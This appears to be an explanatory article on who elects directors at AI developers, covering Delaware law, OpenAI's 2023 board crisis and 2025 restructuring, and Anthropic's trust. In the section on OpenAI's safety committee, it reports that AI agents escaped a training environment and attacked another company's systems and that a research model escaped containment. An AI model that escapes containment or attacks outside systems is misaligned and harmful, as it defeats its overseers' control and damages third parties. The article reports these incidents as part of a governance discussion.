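# Board seats for outsiders, workers and the public at AI companies

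## What a board does and who chooses its members

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets the company's direction and approves its largest transactions. In most companies the shareholders elect the board's members, but some companies and countries let others fill seats, including employees, governments, charities and trustees who guard a stated mission. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in such seats because a handful of companies make decisions about AI systems that largely affect people who own none of the companies' shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lets a trust elect most of its board. Reformers have proposed seats at AI developers for ethicists, employees, government appointees and ordinary citizens.

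The value of such a seat depends on company law, which in the United States mostly means Delaware law. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) found that about 70% of the large US companies that had signed a well-known 2019 statement on corporate purpose were incorporated in Delaware. Anthropic is also incorporated there.

### What the board decides

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, directors meet a few times a year, and full-time officers run the company in between. The board normally chooses those officers. It also declares dividends, issues shares, and takes the first step toward a merger or a change to the company's charter, the founding document that overrides its other internal rules.

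The board is also responsible for strategy. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI, treats replacing staff with AI systems as a board matter. But a product launch or a worrying test result may never reach the directors unless managers bring it to them or the board has reserved the subject for itself. A director's influence therefore depends on which matters come before the board as well as on having a vote.

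Unless the company's rules require more, over half the directors must be present for a board to make a decision, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, so three votes can be enough. A lone outsider can argue and put a dissent on the record but cannot block a decision. Boards may also delegate much of their power to committees, which can have as few as one member, so an outsider can sit on the board and still be left out of some decisions.

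### How directors arrive and leave

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets a default of one vote per share, but a charter can give some shares more votes than others, which is how founders of some technology companies keep control with a minority of the stock. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Usually every candidate wins, because the board nominates only as many people as there are seats. Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that the chief executive normally influences the nominations. Shareholders who dislike the choice can run rival candidates in a "proxy fight", in which each side collects authority to vote on behalf of absent shareholders.

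Holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The main exception is a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years. Shareholders can remove those directors only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. If a seat falls vacant, the remaining directors can usually fill it.

### Kinds of director, and people who are not directors

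A non-executive director sits on the board but does not work in the company's management. An independent director is a non-executive with no material financial or personal tie to the company or its managers. Independence depends on these ties, not on who nominated the director. In Delaware, for example, nomination by someone with a stake in a deal does not by itself count as evidence that the director is compromised. A founder can therefore fill a board with legally independent directors who share the founder's views.

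A public-interest director's job is to represent the public or a stated social purpose, whoever appoints them. A worker director is chosen by the employees or their union. The categories overlap, though worker directors on the payroll will rarely meet independence tests. In Germany and the Nordic countries, employees have a legal right to elect part of the board, an arrangement called codetermination.

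Observers attend board meetings but are not members and cannot vote. They typically have a contract with the company that lets them read the board's papers and join the discussion, though the company can often ask them to leave for sensitive items. An advisory panel is separate from the board, and managers decide what to show it and whether to follow its advice.

Rights to information also differ. A Delaware director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that refuses must prove that the purpose is improper. An ordinary shareholder has to state a proper purpose, show that the records specifically relate to it, and accept redactions. Observers and panel members, in those roles, have whatever information rights their agreements give them.

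### To whom directors owe a duty

All directors have a fiduciary duty to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). In Delaware, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, no matter who chose them. A union's nominee to the board of an ordinary Delaware company would owe it to the shareholders too.

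Directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders, according to the courts' formula as the Delaware lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) set it out in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Shareholders are "residual claimants" in this formula, meaning that they get what is left once the company has paid everyone else. Directors may consider other groups only as a means to that end. A board can raise wages or delay a product for safety's sake if it judges that the company will gain in the long run, but it cannot announce a different goal. In a 2010 judgment that Bebchuk and Tallarita quote, a Delaware judge refused to accept a policy that openly sought not to maximise a company's economic value for its shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that."

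Since 2013 Delaware has offered an alternative, the public benefit corporation. The law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* reports that AI companies are among those now using this form, and that nearly two dozen public benefit corporations trade on public markets or plan to. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and one or more specific public benefits named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, reports that the company's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

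Courts had few chances to interpret the balancing duty before the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies. Short of cash in 2025, MPower accepted a refinancing that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of directors with no personal interest in the deal had approved it after taking outside advice and looking for alternatives. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have found better terms.

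Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available to shareholders, which would have given the plaintiffs a recognised argument. The court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation. It dismissed the suit under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and the choice was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Greco and Guarnera note that the court left open whether judges might one day ask if a board had struck a reasonable balance. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) warned that the public benefit form is "not a free pass" and advised boards to keep a clear record that they had considered each interest.

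So directors of a public benefit corporation may put the mission ahead of the price, but making them do so is much harder. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to outsiders because of the public benefit or the company's effects on them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the threshold would be $2 billion of stock. A user harmed by an AI system cannot bring the claim, and large shareholders are the least likely to complain that a board cared too little about everyone else. The MPower plaintiffs challenged the committee's search for alternatives only as it affected their own financial interests. The company must report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but to the public only if its own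 rules require it.

This is not unique to Delaware. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares the duty across common-law countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and India, where statutes make more room for employees' interests. It finds that employees' ability to enforce the duty is "exceptionally limited".

### How a share class can carry a board seat without a stake

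A charter can set who elects the directors as well as what their duties are. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and that right does not have to depend on a financial stake in the company.

Suppose a company has 10 million ordinary shares, owned by investors and staff, and 100 "Class M" shares, owned by a charitable foundation. The Class M shares carry no right to dividends or sale proceeds, but they entitle the foundation to elect three of the five directors. The ordinary shareholders elect the other two. An investor who bought all 10 million ordinary shares would own the company's entire economic value and could still lose every board vote by three to two. That investor could not dismiss the foundation's directors without cause, because only Class M holders can vote to do so. If one of those three directors resigned, the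 foundation's other two could by default choose the replacement.

A charter may also give particular directors extra votes, so a group can control a board without holding most of its seats. For example, a single foundation director with five votes would outvote four colleagues with one vote each.

Anthropic's trust holds shares of this general type, which Morley and colleagues describe as carrying a very small financial claim. Under any such scheme, the right to elect directors lasts only as long as the charter clause that creates it, so the rules for amending the charter matter as much as the number of seats. In Delaware, a holder who can elect most of the board also counts as a controlling shareholder, however little money it has in the company. Deals between that holder and the company are therefore safe from challenge only if they receive special approval or are fair.

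### The argument for representation

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that telling directors to look after everyone is not enough, because directors respond to the people who can reward and remove them. About 99% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms give directors substantial amounts of stock, and stock makes up more than half of directors' total pay. The two also examined twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, the association whose 2019 statement promised to "deliver value" to all stakeholders. Stock accounted for 56% of non-executive directors' pay at these companies, and none of the companies mentioned stakeholders' interests in its disclosures as a factor in setting that pay.

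Directors also have career reasons to favour shareholders. A weak share price invites takeovers and proxy fights, which tend to cost directors their seats. One study cited by Bebchuk and Tallarita found that a drop in valuation from the upper to the lower quartile raised a company's chance of being a takeover target by 7 percentage points, against a base rate of 6%. Employees, customers and neighbours have no comparable power over directors. Past behaviour is consistent with these incentives. Many US states passed laws that let directors weigh stakeholders' interests, but Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence suggests that corporate leaders did not use this freedom to protect stakeholders.

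These findings come from large listed companies. A privately held AI developer does not face hostile bids, though its need for the next round of investment may put at least as much pressure on its directors. With that caveat, the same reasoning applies to AI developers, particularly public benefit corporations, whose directors have an added duty but are still elected by shareholders. If directors serve whoever elects them, people who want the board to protect someone else should change who elects it.

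Bebchuk and Tallarita do not draw that conclusion. They doubt that anyone could decide how many seats each group deserves, or organise an election among a company's customers. They see no equivalent of stock pay or proxy fights to keep a group's director faithful to the group. They also object that a minority of such directors would lose the votes that mattered, and that a board of rival delegates might deadlock. These objections are weaker against some designs. A company's customers keep changing, but its employees are a known list of people, and several European countries already run elections among them. If a share class elects a majority of the board, its directors cannot be outvoted, but keeping them faithful becomes a more serious problem because the other directors cannot stop them.

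### The reply: use laws and contracts instead

The standard alternative is to protect outsiders through laws and contracts rather than through the board. On the shareholder-first view associated with the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, workers should rely on employment law and their contracts, while directors serve the shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita favour a similar remedy out of concern for stakeholders. They support labour laws, consumer rules and carbon taxes, which change what is profitable for a company, whoever sits on its board. They also fear that faith in well-meaning directors makes boards less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anyone else, and that it weakens demand for legislation.

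This seems right wherever good law exists. A statute binds every firm in an industry, including those whose boards would never act voluntarily. But a law protects nobody until it is passed, and contracts don't protect people who never dealt with the company. Anthropic's founders, according to their lawyers, chose an unusual board partly because AI companies did not yet face the outside constraints that other powerful technologies do. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which narrows that gap. A board also sees plans and test results that regulators may learn of late or never, which is an argument for relying on both laws and boards.

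### Five questions to ask of any seat

1. Who appoints its holder? The body that formally elects a director may only be approving a name that management supplied.
2. How many votes does it carry, and out of how many?
3. What must the company tell the holder, and can the holder go to court to get it?
4. Who can remove the holder, and do they need a reason?
5. To whom does the holder owe a duty, and can those people enforce it?

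## OpenAI: a nonprofit board and the dismissal of its chief executive

In 2016 Sam Altman, a co-founder of the AI developer OpenAI and later its chief executive, told The New Yorker that the organisation was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he were not involved in OpenAI, he would want to know why its leaders got to decide what happened to him. His remarks appeared in a profile by Tad Friend, which Lashinsky (2016) called remarkable in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. Years later, Marcus asked in *Sam Altman, then and now* what had become of the "wide swaths of the world".

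OpenAI has never held such an election. The directors of its nonprofit choose their own colleagues and successors. *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, compares the earlier plan with one Altman was describing by 2023, in which representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions would write a document setting out what AI systems should and should not do. The public would then have some influence over the rules through governments, but no seat on a board. OpenAI has more recently suggested a public wealth fund, which would distribute money but not give the public a vote.

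OpenAI's board had a legal duty to humanity and the power to dismiss the chief executive. The directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founders believed AI might be dangerous enough to call for an unusual corporate structure, according to New Yorker reporting quoted in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, and the board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest backers, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors in the investment terms to view their money "in the spirit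 of a donation". Microsoft put in or promised about $13 billion and received no board seat.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote its directors out. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the nonprofit and its mission, not to the subsidiary's investors, who could neither elect nor remove them. The only outsider with legal standing to hold the directors to that duty was Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

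### Five days in November 2023

Three departures during 2023 had left the board with six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment, it cited her expertise in AI policy and strategy. The outsiders held no equity in the company, and with three of the six votes they could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them.

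*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes how Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and explanatory text and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages. He alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about safety procedures. He told one director that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of concerns they already had.

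On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The only reason the board gave in its statement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it offered no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

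Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return, and Murati sided with them. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, which was ready to hire their colleagues. By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually threatened to leave, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Sutskever signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

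Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

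### What the directors said afterwards

The directors' reasons came out slowly. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board.

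The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, reached a milder conclusion in March 2024. It found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, that worries about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the directors doubted Altman's honesty rather than objecting to a particular product, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about safety.

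More details emerged from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that much of the evidence in his memos had come from Murati. He said that the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced in board matters, and that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Gioino reports that when the case went to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but it did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

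### Why the decision did not hold

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had joined the board believing OpenAI's structure might let the company govern itself in the public interest. Their experience had led them to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments had to regulate AI developers.

Money mattered during those five days. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a licence to its technology and could afford to hire its entire staff. The dismissal also put in doubt a deal in which employees were about to sell some of their shares, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. This pressure didn't work the way Bebchuk and Tallarita describe for ordinary boards, where directors hold stock and fear takeovers. OpenAI's outside directors held no stock and had no shareholders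 to fear, and they voted against the investors' interests. But the board couldn't order employees to stay, and without them OpenAI would have been worth very little to the mission or to anyone else.

A competing explanation is that this particular board was at fault. Its information came largely from the people it was supposed to oversee. It had no lasting successor ready and went through two interim chief executives in three days. It had not prepared Microsoft or the senior managers for the dismissal, and it gave the staff no evidence to judge it by. Murati, the source of much of Sutskever's material, signed the letter against the directors. On this view, a board with its own investigators, a credible replacement and a few respected allies inside the company might have won.

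Both readings are partly right, but the second is less reassuring than it seems. Toner later explained that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to organise against them as soon as he suspected anything. Consulting managers or Microsoft would have built support but also warned him. A fuller public explanation would have carried less risk, and failing to give one looks like a clear mistake. Employees who heard only that Altman had not been candid had little reason to give up a share sale to support the board. It is impossible to know whether the evidence would have persuaded enough of them. The case shows that financial pressure can defeat a board with full legal control, but not that it always will, since it involved a single, poorly prepared dismissal of a popular founder.

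The attempt may even have set back the directors' cause. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who, with Idan Reiter, has compared OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left.

### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

Altman's dismissal and return also led to OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated, because OpenAI held charitable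 assets in his state.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, wrote letters urging both officials to block the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI, a group of California charities, asked Bonta to ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets went to an independent nonprofit. Both campaigns focused on who controlled the charity and its money. The final conditions do not reserve a board seat for anyone elected by the public, nominated by a government, or chosen by OpenAI's users or employees.

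In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had changed the plan in discussion with the two states, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Public officials with no seat at OpenAI thus made a decision stick against the company's wishes, which its directors had failed to do in 2023. The officials had legal authority, and OpenAI could not comfortably complete the deal while they might challenge it in court. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the revised plan, given the concessions he had secured.

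### The terms of October 2025

In the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business. Its control comes from a special share class called Class N, much like the imaginary Class M shares described earlier. This control does not depend on the Foundation's ownership stake, which was initially around a quarter of the company.

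Under the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds the Class N shares. The board can also remove directors, but neither state's text describes that power as "sole", so it is unclear whether other shareholders can remove them too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or a material part of its assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for certain issues of an existing class.

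Another term of the deal exempts "safety and security issues" from the usual balancing in a public benefit corporation. On these issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, called this one of two "silver linings" of the deal. The term's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety issues. One director may see a product's launch date as a commercial matter and another may see it as a safety matter, and the company's board will usually be the first to classify it.

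The company must also publish a report on its mission every year, whereas the Delaware statute requires only a report to shareholders every two years. Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or any loss of the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The office may hire experts to study such a proposal and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. The memorandum gives the attorney general no outright veto, but a court in San Francisco can hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

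The main weakness is that the Foundation's directors and the company's directors are mostly the same people. For instance, when the company wants to sell a major asset, its directors approve the sale, and most of them then meet as the Foundation's board to decide whether to permit it. To address this, California requires annual training on the difference between directors' duties to the two organizations, provided by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The states also required that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

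Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an October 2025 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though it was soon reversed. Weissman's objection is stronger for the period since then, because the overlap between the boards makes an open conflict between them unlikely.

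### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most specific power belongs to a committee of its board. OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May of that year. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, which was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman left it in September 2024. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the committee gained authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI must notify California before it makes any material change to this authority.

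The committee may review safety practices in the development and release of models. It can demand protective measures, and it can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all board and committee meetings. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given, which is much better access than most board observers have. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

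On paper, the committee answers two of the complaints about 2023. Its members have a right to information, and they can stop a product without dismissing anyone. It's less clear that they have the capacity to use these powers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, cites Not For Private Gain's doubts about how much a handful of part-time directors can do. The Foundation is entitled to reasonable free help from the company's staff, and its own board makes the final decision on how much it needs, but that help would come from employees of the company under review.

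The committee came under strain in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused work on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

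OpenAI's announcement describes new monitoring, stronger isolation of training systems and the staff who must respond to alerts, but does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. Altman publicly defended the decision, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused training again after an internal research model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

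The public record does not show whether the committee ordered either pause, approved it or only heard about it. The terms expressly let the committee halt a release, but these dangers arose in training, before any release. A demand to stop training might count as a protective measure, though the memorandum does not mention one.

The committee had clear authority over Astra's release. OpenAI released the model within weeks of the August announcement, so the committee evidently did not block it, but its reasons are not public. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee asked hard questions and received good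 answers. California's attorney general separately subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

### The board in late 2026

The Foundation's board had eleven members in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards. Altman also sits on both, as does D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who remains. The newest members are two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whom OpenAI appointed in July. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing.

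Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. That is too sweeping, since D'Angelo is a member, but no current director owes a seat to an outside constituency. *OpenAI Report Card* also questions the directors' independence on financial grounds. It lists a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo hold personal stakes, and a partnership with Sierra, which Taylor runs. These ties don't prove that anyone acted improperly, but tests of independence are meant to detect ties of this kind.

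Kolter and Paul Christiano are the two directors who serve only the Foundation. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. His appointment in September met the states' requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In a public post that Сизов quotes, Christiano wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term, and that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

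He is the clearest case since Toner of a director who joined OpenAI's board while openly doubting the company's safety. He has better access to information than she had, and a committee with a defined power to stop releases. But he has fewer colleagues without ties to the business. In 2023 the outsiders needed one more vote for a majority. Kolter and Christiano would need four votes from people who sit on the company's board to have the Foundation remove a company director, if all eleven members voted.

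### What a share listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In November, Brockman said he expected OpenAI to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

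OpenAI has not announced a change to the Foundation's control as part of these plans, and a listing would not require one. The company could sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation kept its Class N shares and went on appointing every director. A listing would make it easier for some public investors to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because they would need only $2 million worth of shares instead of 2% of the company. An investor could sue to defend the mission or to complain that the board had given profit too little weight.

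The greater risk to the structure is that investors might pay less for shares that carry so little power. Fried told Gioino that if this made a listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The Foundation's board can also choose to give up its Class N shares after giving California the required notice. Nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the board of the company seeking to raise the money.

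## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who own no shares in the company and elect four of its seven directors. The trustees do not sit on the company's board themselves, whereas most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on OpenAI's board. The trust kept its right to elect four directors when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. But the listing also gave the company's seven founders a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters and gave employees a say in some disputes over the trust.

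### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Delaware also allows a "purpose trust", which serves a goal rather than particular people. Morley and colleagues chose this form when they designed Anthropic's trust. The trust holds a special class of share, Class T, and has a purpose that matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. A Delaware trust institution handles the formalities that keep the arrangement under Delaware law.

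Because a purpose can't sue, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public. Two attorneys general could set terms for OpenAI's restructuring because its nonprofit held charitable assets. Anthropic began as a for-profit company, so state officials had no similar basis to intervene.

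When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that public benefit status was not enough, because directors would still answer only to stockholders. It intended the trust to be "a different kind of stockholder" to whom most directors would answer.

The company did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It had rarer cases in mind, in which the trust could, for example, make sure that executives had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else. The company's 2026 share filing goes further and denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Their role is to choose directors and give advice.

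To do either well, the trustees need information, and they may request whatever is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), explains that under the rules in force just before the listing, these steps included transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to press or replace the directors they elected, though it does not give them a veto.

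### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

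The trustees have chosen their own successors since then. A majority of them appoints each new trustee after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus for the share sale, reports that terms last one year and that trustees can renew them without limit. The designers wanted short terms so that trustees would regularly reassess one another.

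Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October (Kahn, 2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic linked to AI's growing role in geopolitics, also joined but has since left. Only three of the five places were filled before Stubbs arrived, and one was still vacant when the company filed its final prospectus.

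The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the share filing in detail, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The membership supports his view, since no current trustee built a career on the technical problem of controlling AI systems, as Christiano did. Anthropic replies that it wants expertise across many areas, and that Bernanke's will help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. That is a good reason to appoint him, but it doesn't help much with the company's own example from 2023, in which the trustees must judge whether executives are testing a dangerous model properly. To make that judgment, they would need to use their right to request resources and hire technical help.

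### A slow start

Anthropic let the trust elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money: at first one of five, then two, then three. The trust gained the right to elect a third in November 2024. But its first appointee, Jay Kreps, had only joined the board that year, and the trust was slow to fill the other seats.

The trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, as Anthropic noted at the time. By then a new charter had enlarged the board to seven seats, four of them for the trust's appointees. The majority ended about a month later, when Kreps resigned in May, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

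The seat was still empty in late October, after Anthropic had prepared the founders' special share and filed for its listing. The trustees may have wanted to find the right person, and a fourth appointee might not have changed anything. Even so, the trust had the legal right to a majority for almost two years but held one for only a few weeks.

The table shows the board in late October 2026, just before the listing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, names the members, and loops shows who elects them.

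| Director | Position | Elected before the listing by | Seat filled after the listing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president; chairs the board | Common shareholders | General shareholder vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | Investors with voting preferred shares | General shareholder vote |
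| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | Previously Jay Kreps | The trust | The trust |

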